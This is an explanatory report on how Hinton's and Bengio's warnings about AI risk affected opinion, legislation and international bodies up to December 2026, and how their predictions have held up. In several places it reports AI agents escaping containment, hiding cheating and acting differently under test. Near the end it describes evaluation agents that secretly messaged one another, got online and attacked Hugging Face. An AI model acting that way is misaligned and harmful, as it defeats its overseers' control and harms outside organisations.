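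By 2026, worry about AI was widespread among Americans. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five random-sample surveys and found that more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively in every one. In Pew's survey of June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. The ratio was more than five to one, compared with about two to one in 2021, when Pew worded the question slightly differently. In a separate series of surveys, however, Gallup found that attitudes improved for two years before worsening in 2026.

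*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September, found that 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival and another 35% were somewhat concerned. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, which is close to what the pause letter had demanded. However, the poll followed a wave of news about rogue AI agents, so the events of 2026 influenced these answers at least as much as anything Hinton or Bengio said in 2023.

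Public concern about extinction is also fairly shallow. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in early summer 2026, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain calls this a "curious phenomenon" in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who advocate regulation, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting political pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that people worry more about lost jobs and damage to mental health.

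### The charge of distraction

Many researchers who study the harm AI already does thought the warnings made their work harder. The pause letter's first footnote cites a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Within days, the four objected that the letter dwelt on imaginary machine minds and ignored what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers and taking people's data to build their products. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, called the talk of extinction a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that was hijacking attention from the problems regulators needed to solve.

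In June, the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. It called fearmongering about existential risk "not constructive". Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics, described the extinction statement as "openly regulatory interference", according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026).

This description is partly unfair to the pause letter, which mentioned propaganda, jobs and liability. It better fits the extinction statement, which mentions no present harm. In the Center for AI Safety's press release, however, Hendrycks said the world had to deal with immediate risks as well.

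The critics claimed, among other things, that people have limited attention, so worry about extinction displaces worry about bias or fraud. They also claimed that the warnings work as marketing and bring AI companies more investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the marketing claim and offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused both the investment boom and the fear. It accepts that executives could distract from present harms by opposing regulation and promising to regulate themselves, but they could do that without mentioning extinction.

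### An experiment on 10,800 people

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether fear of extinction displaces other worries. They ran three survey experiments in 2024, recruiting all participants through Prolific. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

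The experiment divided participants into four groups. One group saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another saw five about immediate harms, a third saw five about benefits, and the control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

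If the distraction theory is right, people who saw the extinction headlines should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table shows how much their ratings differed from the control group's.

| Rating | First result | Result in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
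| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

"Significant" here means significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses. The researchers had registered 69 in advance, and without a correction they could expect three or four to appear significant by chance.

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The only evidence for the distraction theory is a drop of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with more people. The reported p-value implies that the third experiment is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so any distraction effect is probably small. Participants in every group also thought AI was more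 likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

The experiment has limits as a test of the critics' case. Participants saw a few headlines once and answered straight away, while the critics were complaining about months of coverage. By 2024 the control group had also lived through a year of warnings. Participants could also give every danger a high rating, whereas parliaments have limited time for hearings and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts the result as evidence about individuals but says that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

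Evidence about institutions is thinner, but it also shows little sign that the warnings drew attention or money away from present harms. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that in the Swedish press, articles about short-term risks increased more after ChatGPT than articles about long-term ones. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) used a language model to classify the AI risks in news coverage around the world, and only about 3.5% of them were existential. Funding for work on present harms did not obviously fall either. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years, a much higher annual rate than its previous grant. Present harms might still have received even more coverage and money without the warnings.

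### How the converts replied

Hinton first answered the critics in May 2023, when he told CNN that the concerns Gebru and others had raised at Google were less "existentially serious" than machines taking over. The critics objected to ranking the dangers this way, by how bad they could get, because today's systems were already harming people and a takeover was hypothetical.

Bengio, who had complained in 2018 that fear of superintelligence was a distraction, answered more fully in his 2024 essay. People had asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because it left no room to discuss human rights. He replied that a democracy discusses many problems at once, and that nobody tells climate campaigners to be quiet so that others can talk about child labour. The philosopher Huw Price had made much the same point against *Nature* in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), asking why people shouldn't care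 about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

The reply works well for measures that serve both purposes. Independent audits and legal liability, both on the pause letter's list, would help someone wrongly refused a loan by a computer and might also restrain a company building something dangerous. The reply works less well for measures that serve only one purpose. A limit on training very large models does nothing about a biased hiring program that runs on a laptop, and a legislature with time for one bill has to choose which problem to address. The two sides are then arguing about how likely the catastrophe is, as Ng and Bengio do, rather than about distraction.

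## Did the warnings change what governments did?

Governments gave Bengio several official jobs and asked both men for advice, but by December 2026 had turned few of the two scientists' demands into binding law. Bengio's influence is clearest in official assessments of AI risk and in a European code of practice. There is much less evidence that either man changed policy in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

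### How to tell influence from coincidence

Most AI policy dates from after the spring of 2023, so the timing of a measure is very little evidence that the warnings caused it. An official crediting Hinton or Bengio with a decision is better evidence, although politicians also cite famous scientists to support decisions they have already made. The best evidence is that one of the two men wrote a document or ran the body that produced it. Even then, he may have influenced only its contents, since someone else could have done the job if he had refused.

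At least three other things influenced governments. ChatGPT let ministers and their staff see for themselves what AI could do. The heads of AI companies lobbied governments directly, and on 16 May 2023, ten weeks before Bengio testified, Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful AI systems. Organisations that had worried about AI for years, such as the Future of Life Institute, had proposals ready and donors' money to promote them.

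In 2026, the office of Rep. Whitesides explicitly credited a warning for a bill, though the warning came from people other than the researchers covered here. The office announced that the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act "responds directly" to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies. They had asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The bill would have CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, track how far AI systems can carry out AI research by themselves.

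### Advice to senators and officials

Bengio testified to the Senate on 25 July 2023, at a hearing led by the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley. Both senators stressed that legislation was urgently needed, according to Gibson Dunn's *Senate Judiciary Committee Seeks Guidance on Effective AI Regulation*. The other witnesses were Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei (Hendrix, 2023, *Senate Hearing on Principles for AI Regulation*).

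In an essay based on this testimony, Bengio called for licences for organisations that build powerful AI, independent audits, and legal liability to discourage carelessness. He also wanted public investment in much more safety research and in secure laboratories, under international oversight, to develop defences against rogue AI.

That September, Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a law that included a licensing body and legal liability. The outline matched much of what Bengio had asked for, but Altman had also asked for licences. Congress never passed the law. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the same two senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill three years later.

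Hinton's advice is harder to trace because he gave much of it in private. In May 2024 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that people in Downing Street had consulted him. He said he expected AI to destroy many jobs and enrich the already rich, so he had recommended a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, but Britain did not introduce one.

In July 2025 Hinton told a conference in Shanghai that countries should set up a network of institutes to study how to train AI not to want to take control. At the same conference, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Li's officials must have prepared his proposal before Hinton spoke, so the timing doesn't show whether Hinton influenced it.

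### Bletchley and the British institute

Britain had begun to act before Hinton left Google. On 24 April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models. A month later Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and the government's statement afterwards included "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. Six days later the Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction. Sunak responded that the government was looking at it "very carefully", and in June he announced a summit.

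The scientists' statement therefore reached a prime minister who was already spending money on the problem and had heard about it from the companies. When Sunak introduced the summit in October, he gave another source for his concern. According to *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans*, Britain's intelligence community had given stark warnings, including of the "most unlikely but extreme" possibility that humanity could lose control of AI, though he added that people did not need to lose sleep over it.

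Little more than seven months after the open letter calling for a pause, the United States, China and 26 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration with the European Union. They recognised that the most capable AI could cause catastrophic harm, but the declaration did not oblige them to take any specific action. According to the official record of the discussions, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023), participants concluded that current models posed no existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build systems able to escape human control. But they thought the evidence was too weak to rule out a future threat, and that it might be right to restrict or even pause some development.

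The UK government announced that governments and companies had also agreed on a plan to test powerful models before and after release. The plan relied on the companies' cooperation. Britain turned its taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute to do its share of the testing. The institute's remit ranged from bias and misinformation to the complete loss of human control, according to the government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

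Bengio played a modest part in the institute. He sat on the taskforce's advisory board, which later advised the institute. But the taskforce's chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had published his own warning about a race to "God-like AI" two weeks before Hinton's resignation. The institute has outlasted Sunak's government and is now called the AI Security Institute. In October 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block on American laboratories giving the institute early access to their models, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

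### The report that Bengio chairs

Bengio also got his most important job at the Bletchley summit. On its last day, Sunak said that Bengio had agreed to chair the first report of an international expert panel (Newsday, *Harris and Sunak due to discuss cutting-edge AI risks at UK summit*, 2023). Governments wanted a shared account of what the most capable AI systems could do and what risks they posed. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated people to advise on the report.

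The panel published an interim report in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, each shortly before an international summit. The panel sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and effects on society, such as lost jobs, and classes loss of control as a malfunction. In the 2026 edition, the experts noted that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes the tests less reliable.

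The mandate limits how far Bengio can use the report to promote his own views. The report may not recommend policies, and it has to represent disagreement among experts. The interim edition stated that experts disagreed about how plausible loss of control was, although Bengio had been warning about it for a year.

The report's most influential idea may be the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before the evidence is clear may impose rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait, a dangerous ability may appear before they have any defence. In July 2025, legislative staff in California quoted this passage in their analysis of SB 53, an AI safety bill. The quotation is direct evidence that lawmakers used the report, though it does not show that the passage changed anyone's vote. The United States, which had backed the first full edition of the report, declined to back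 the second.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". In 2024 the European Commission asked independent experts to write a code of practice explaining how, and made Bengio one of the chairs responsible for the part on safety. Companies that sign the final code, published in July 2025, agree to assess four risks in particular: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

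This is the best-documented case of either man influencing binding rules. Bengio helped write a text that large companies use to comply with the AI Act, and it covers the danger he had warned about. But he did not create the legal duty. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT and before he changed his mind, and legislators later added the rules on general-purpose models.

### A presidential order and its repeal

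Two days before the Bletchley summit, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required developers to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, about five times the estimated total for GPT-4, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order covered, among others, models that could evade human control by deception, which is close to what Bengio had described to the Senate.

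The order does not mention Bengio or Hinton, and it has several other explanations. Biden's staff built on voluntary commitments that seven companies had made in July. Politico reported that researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that had received money from Open Philanthropy, helped draft the reporting rules. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI villain had added to the president's worries.

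Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The next month his vice-president, J. D. Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. If the warnings helped produce the order, their effect in Washington did not last.

Some federal oversight later returned. Roll Call reported that Trump signed an order in 2026 setting up voluntary government reviews of the most advanced new AI models. That September, after AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, six companies signed a White House accord on safety measures, which had no formal means of enforcement. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by December a White House body called the SI Force had given developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. They describe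 the administration's current approach as in effect requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model.

Bengio had asked for something similar in 2023, but little evidence links his request to the administration's policy three years later. By then officials could respond to the behaviour of real AI agents and to warnings from the companies' own employees.

### What the two men proposed together

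Hinton and Bengio made their most detailed joint proposals in a position paper they led in October 2023. *Science* published a revised version with 25 authors in May 2024, titled *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors wanted companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

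They also wanted governments to prepare rules that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain levels of ability and would relax if progress slowed. This was an answer to the evidence dilemma, because a government could agree to strict rules for systems that might never exist without restricting today's harmless ones. But such rules require someone to measure when a system has reached the relevant level, which could be hard if a model behaves differently during tests.

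Under the paper's proposals, developers of dangerous systems would have to show that their plans were safe, as companies building nuclear plants do. Regulators would need far more money to check such claims. The paper compared the $10 million annual budget of America's AI Safety Institute with the $6.7 billion budget of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines.

| Proposal | What the United States and the EU had adopted by December 2026 |
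|---|---|
| A third of AI research budgets for safety and ethics | Neither requires it |
| Compulsory reports of serious incidents | Required by the EU and California for the most powerful models |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Partly: California protects some employees of AI developers |
| Licences for exceptionally capable models | Not in law, though a Senate bill would create them |
| Power to halt dangerous systems | Partly: the European Commission can have a model withdrawn from the EU market |

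Most of the measures governments adopted help them find out what companies are doing. Governments have been slower to give anyone the power to stop companies. Stopping a company costs it more than monitoring it does, and requires officials to make difficult technical judgements.

### California's two bills

In August 2024, Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders in support of SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, calling it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. The state could have sued developers if their failure to take proper care led to serious harm.

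The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, an established safety group, was one of the bill's sponsors. Hinton and Bengio had not written the bill, so its contents are better credited to that group than to them. LeCun, Ng, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Legislators passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, which could give people a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

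Newsom then convened a group of experts to advise him on a different approach. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on the group's advice. His office wrote in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision* that the bill "enacts recommendations" of the group. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

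A year after SB 1047 failed, California enacted a weaker law, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report the most serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Unlike SB 1047, which Hinton and Bengio had called a minimum, it does not require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down. The official credit for SB 53 goes to Newsom's experts, but Hinton and Bengio may have helped to keep attention on the issue, and Bengio's international report informed the legislature's work.

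Opposition to state laws like these has had mixed success. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A bipartisan draft in 2026 would have blocked state rules on AI model development for three years. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws. The lawmakers behind the three states' laws have called on the companies to agree on an independently verified slowdown until safety research catches up, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

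### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 Hinton and Bengio signed a much more radical statement from the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Other signatories included Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

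Hinton's position had changed considerably since May 2023, when he called a six-month pause unrealistic and was unsure whether stopping was desirable. The new statement was narrower in that it would let companies keep building AI short of superintelligence, but it had no end date and its conditions would be hard to satisfy. The signatories did not say how anyone would recognise scientific agreement or tell when a company was about to build superintelligence.

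No government has adopted the prohibition. Senator Bernie Sanders has come closest to taking it up in Congress. After the midterm elections, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported his call to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Hinton may have influenced him, since the two had discussed AI in public at Georgetown University in November 2025. But in the article, Sanders explains his call by saying that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country".

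### Hinton's hour with the senators

On 16 September 2026 Sanders held a private briefing of about an hour for senators from both parties. The speakers were Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the programme.

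Hinton wanted the government to have independent evaluators who could test models. Ma reports that Hinton later said the senators responded well when he compared this to the FDA's approval of medicines. He also compared good regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes, because he did not want it to stop people from developing AI or getting rich from it. The two comparisons do not fit together perfectly, because a drug regulator can refuse to approve a product, which is a kind of brake. A tester without that power can only inform others about the danger.

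The senators were already working on legislation. Gold (2026) reported on 10 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that members of both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described talks about a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Gold and Wu (2026) found in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the company most supportive of the talks.

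On the day of Hinton's briefing, a coalition of advocacy groups also demanded binding standards set by the government, in a letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026). They cited whistleblowers' accounts and the summer's incidents with AI agents. That same morning, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to pass anything before the November elections had almost gone, a situation Hinton's briefing did not change.

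He told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to act. By early December it had three serious bills before it and had passed none. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange for testing of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues explain how they differ:

- The FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
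- The MONITOR Act also relies on independent organisations, but developers would need a licence before they could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models, and let officials limit how quickly AI capabilities grow.

These bills contain much of what Bengio asked for in 2023 and Hinton in 2026. The overlap shows that their ideas have become respectable in Congress, but not that lawmakers got the ideas from them. Voters had also made AI a campaign issue, and 91% of Americans in a poll cited by Newsweek wanted safety guardrails. In November, lawmakers formed a bipartisan caucus to work on AI safety legislation (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*).

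Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act quickly, it might take effect too late for Hinton. Most of the act, apart from the power to issue emergency orders, would take effect 18 months after passage. If it passed in January 2027, companies would not have to follow most of it until July 2028, ten months after Hinton's year ended.

### Bengio at the Security Council

A week after Hinton's briefing, Bengio addressed the UN Security Council. France convened the 2026 meeting, which was the Council's first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable AI systems. Britain had organised the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States held another in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Bengio was also due to speak by video at a debate in September 2025, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate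 on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

By then Bengio was also co-chair of a scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly had created in 2025. He told the Council that "the dangers are real and imminent," as quoted in Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio proposed that developers should have to show independent experts that a system was safe before training it and again before releasing it. He wanted governments to license frontier AI, as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and to make developers carry liability insurance. Insurers would then have a financial reason to check a company's safety measures. But insurance works best for harms that a company could afford to pay for, and no insurer could cover human extinction. Bengio also called for a common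 definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them.

His requests to the Senate in 2023 had already included licences, outside checks and liability. His evidence had changed more than his demands. In 2023 he mostly described what future systems might do, but in 2026 he described AI agents that had escaped their containment, launched cyberattacks and hidden their cheating.

At the same meeting, Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe, and proposed common standards for measuring AI's capabilities and risks. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). In his October letter to researchers, Bengio called their speeches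 "very similar to mine", but complained that the companies' leaders had often spoken about the risk without doing enough about it.

The Council set up none of the controls Bengio had proposed. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international discussion must not "drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026), while China took the opposite position. The two countries did reach a narrow agreement on AI incidents at about the same time. It overlaps with what Bengio wanted, but his warnings may not have prompted it, since Altman had also called for incident reporting and both governments had just seen AI agents break into other organisations' computers.

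AI came up in 128 of the 194 national statements to the General Assembly that month. Only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many countries discussed access to AI as well as its dangers, so the increase shows that AI had become a more important subject but doesn't show that governments agreed with Bengio.

### The letter on containment

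On 13 October 2026 Hinton and Bengio were among roughly 400 scientists from 34 countries who called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. Developers would at first have to keep such systems cut off from outside networks and under independent oversight. The body would also keep a register of serious security incidents, which would eventually become public.

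Containment standards are easier to write and check than a ban on superintelligence. An inspector can check whether a test computer is connected to the internet, but nobody has a reliable test for superintelligence. LeCun did not sign the letter, but its demand is close to his own view that badly built sandboxes caused the trouble. He considers containment ordinary engineering, while Hinton and Bengio doubt that it would hold something much more intelligent than its builders.

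No such body existed by early December. A few days before the letter came out, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. The White House accord remained voluntary, and the scientists had written that voluntary promises were not enough.

### Did the warnings serve the big companies?

Critics have argued since 2023 that Hinton and Bengio's influence did more harm than good. In October of that year, LeCun wrote on Twitter that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were lobbying for rules that would hurt open AI research, and that Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to that lobbying. He did not accuse the two scientists of wanting this result. Vance made a similar point in Paris, saying that governments should be suspicious when a dominant company asks for safety regulation.

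Regulation can help large companies even if nobody intends it to. Suppose following a safety law costs any developer $2 million a year. A company with an annual budget of $1 billion would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while a company with $10 million would spend 20% and might give up. SB 1047 dealt with this by exempting models that cost less than $100 million to train, but training costs may rise until smaller competitors also cross that threshold.

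Open AI models are harder to regulate because a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies or control what other people do with them. Strict rules on shutdown or liability could therefore discourage publication, leaving the best models in the hands of a few companies. Wiener partly answered this objection by amending SB 1047 so that its shutdown requirement covered only copies under the developer's control. Bengio considers the concentration of power one of the three main dangers of AI, but the licences he proposes could make it worse unless governments design them carefully.

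A guest writer argued in UKTN's *The AI Safety Summit was a success* (2023) that people should take Altman's and Hinton's warnings at their word instead of suspecting a regulatory motive. The behaviour of AI companies is better evidence about motive. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which Hinton and Bengio supported. If Hinton and Bengio had been serving these companies' interests, the companies probably would not have fought the most important bill the two researchers endorsed.

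The charge fits better when companies support milder rules than the scientists want. OpenAI may have been sincere in its enthusiasm for the Senate's duty of care, but a duty to take "reasonable steps" could be easier for it to accept than a licence that regulators can refuse. A company can use Hinton's warnings to argue for national rules and then lobby to keep those rules weak. The advocacy groups that wrote to the Senate in September tried to prevent this by asking that government set the standards rather than the companies, and that states stay free to add stronger ones.

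Some critics also said the warnings led governments to listen to the wrong people. Gill, of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, noted complaints before the Bletchley summit about its "narrow cast list" and its focus on hypothetical dangers, though he thought Sunak deserved credit for trying to lead. Someone who takes catastrophic risk seriously could still object to the guest list, because people who study discrimination or workers' rights might notice failures of oversight that AI researchers and executives miss. Concern about loss of control did not push out other subjects entirely, since Britain's AI Safety Institute included bias and misinformation in its remit.

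The warnings may also have encouraged the race that Hinton and Bengio fear. A government that hears that AI could become more powerful than any weapon may decide to build it before its rivals do, as happened after Szilard's warning about the atomic bomb. American companies now argue that China must not be the first to have AI that improves itself. Bengio rejects that argument because he thinks no country or company is prepared to build such AI safely. It is hard to say how much his warnings contributed to the race, since governments also had economic and military reasons to want powerful AI.

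Bengio does not think the campaign has worked well enough. In the October letter, he wrote that he did not believe enough regulation would come in time, "even while the companies ask for it". He asked researchers who put safety first to leave those companies and work on the problem elsewhere.

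## How have their predictions and views fared since 2023?

Much of what Hinton and Bengio predicted in 2023 about AI's abilities has happened, some of it sooner than they expected. The damage has been much smaller than they feared. By December 2026, AI systems had proved famous mathematical conjectures. They had also broken into other organisations' computers without anyone telling them to, but people had been able to stop them.

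These predictions are hard to judge fairly because both men mostly spoke of what "might" or "could" happen and rarely gave dates. Bengio gave the clearest dates in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (2023), which he wrote for a US government advisory committee. He expected misuse of AI to threaten democracy and national security within one to three years, a period that ended in August 2026. He thought loss of control might become an existential risk "in as little as 5 years", or by August 2028, though he was very uncertain.

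| Subject | What they said in 2023 | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Hinton: AI may well reason better than people in five years; Bengio: a breakthrough may be close | Right about mathematics, less clear elsewhere |
| Autonomous agents | Both: people will turn chatbots into agents that choose their own subgoals | Right |
| Code | Hinton: AI might escape control by writing code that modifies itself | AI writes and runs a great deal of code; no known escape of this kind |
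| False content | Hinton: fakes will flood the internet; Bengio: misuse will threaten democracy | Fakes are common; their effect on elections is hard to show |
| Jobs | Hinton: a whole class of people may become unemployed | Not so far |
| Cyberattacks | Bengio: AI could break into computers and spread | Break-ins, but no known collapse of a bank system or power grid |
| Acting against instructions | Both: AI will pursue goals its makers did not intend | Right, repeatedly in 2026 |
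| Human-level AI | Both: 5 to 20 years | Undecided |

### Reasoning and code

In the spring of 2023 Hinton thought reasoning was the area where people were still better than AI. He had given GPT-4 a riddle about a house with white, blue and yellow rooms. Yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room white in two years. GPT-4 told him to paint the blue rooms yellow, which works, though few people would think of it. *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk* quotes him comparing such reasoning to "an IQ of like 80 or 90". That October he told CBS News that in five years AI "may well be able to reason better than us" (*Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI*, 2023).

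Within about three years, AI was proving mathematical results that no person had managed to prove. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contained a completely new construction. The same month Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refuted two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November.

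These proofs are strong evidence for Hinton's view, because no model could have copied them from the internet. But mathematics suits AI unusually well. A computer can check a proof, so developers can let a model try many times and reward whatever works. It is harder to check whether a peace treaty will last or whether a company should change its strategy. Hinton's prediction was about reasoning in general, and its deadline is October 2028.

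Bengio's hint to the Senate that a breakthrough in reasoning might be close was a good forecast. Fourteen months later, in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. However, OpenAI achieved this by rewarding a language model for good answers, not by building the separate world model Bengio had thought was needed.

Hinton's main worry about code was that AI systems might escape control by rewriting themselves. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, including code they use to build the next models, so it does help improve itself. But people still decide which models to train and release. In the worst known incidents of 2026, agents wrote code to attack other computers, which is closer to what Bengio described to the Senate.

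### False content and jobs

Smithsonian Magazine reported that when Hinton left Google, he expected fake text, pictures and videos to flood the internet soon, and thought ordinary people would be unable to tell them from the truth. Some of this was happening within months. In a statement for a Senate forum, Bengio noted that people were already using AI to make fake nude images of teenagers. He added that someone had removed the safety protections from Meta's Llama 2 model for a few hundred dollars. By December 2026, an EU ban on apps that make fake nude images had taken effect.

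The threat to democracy is harder to judge. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's primary. Such attempts fit Bengio's forecast, but it is much harder to show that fakes have changed the result of a national election.

Hinton also warned CBS that machines might leave "a whole class of people who are unemployed and not valued much". He later grew more worried, telling an interviewer that he would be very concerned if he worked in a call centre, or perhaps as a lawyer, journalist or accountant, PPC Land reported. Mass unemployment had not arrived by the end of 2026, and the number of radiologists, whose jobs he had once written off, had grown. In November 2026 Hinton still said AI could create "a huge gap between rich and poor", according to TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better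 off*. He had given no date for the job losses, so they may still come, but this prediction has the least evidence to support it so far.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most important test of the warnings about loss of control came in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave messages for one another, got online and broke into Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the trouble came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

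OpenAI asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. They found that about 1,200 AI agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and that about 700 had taken part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

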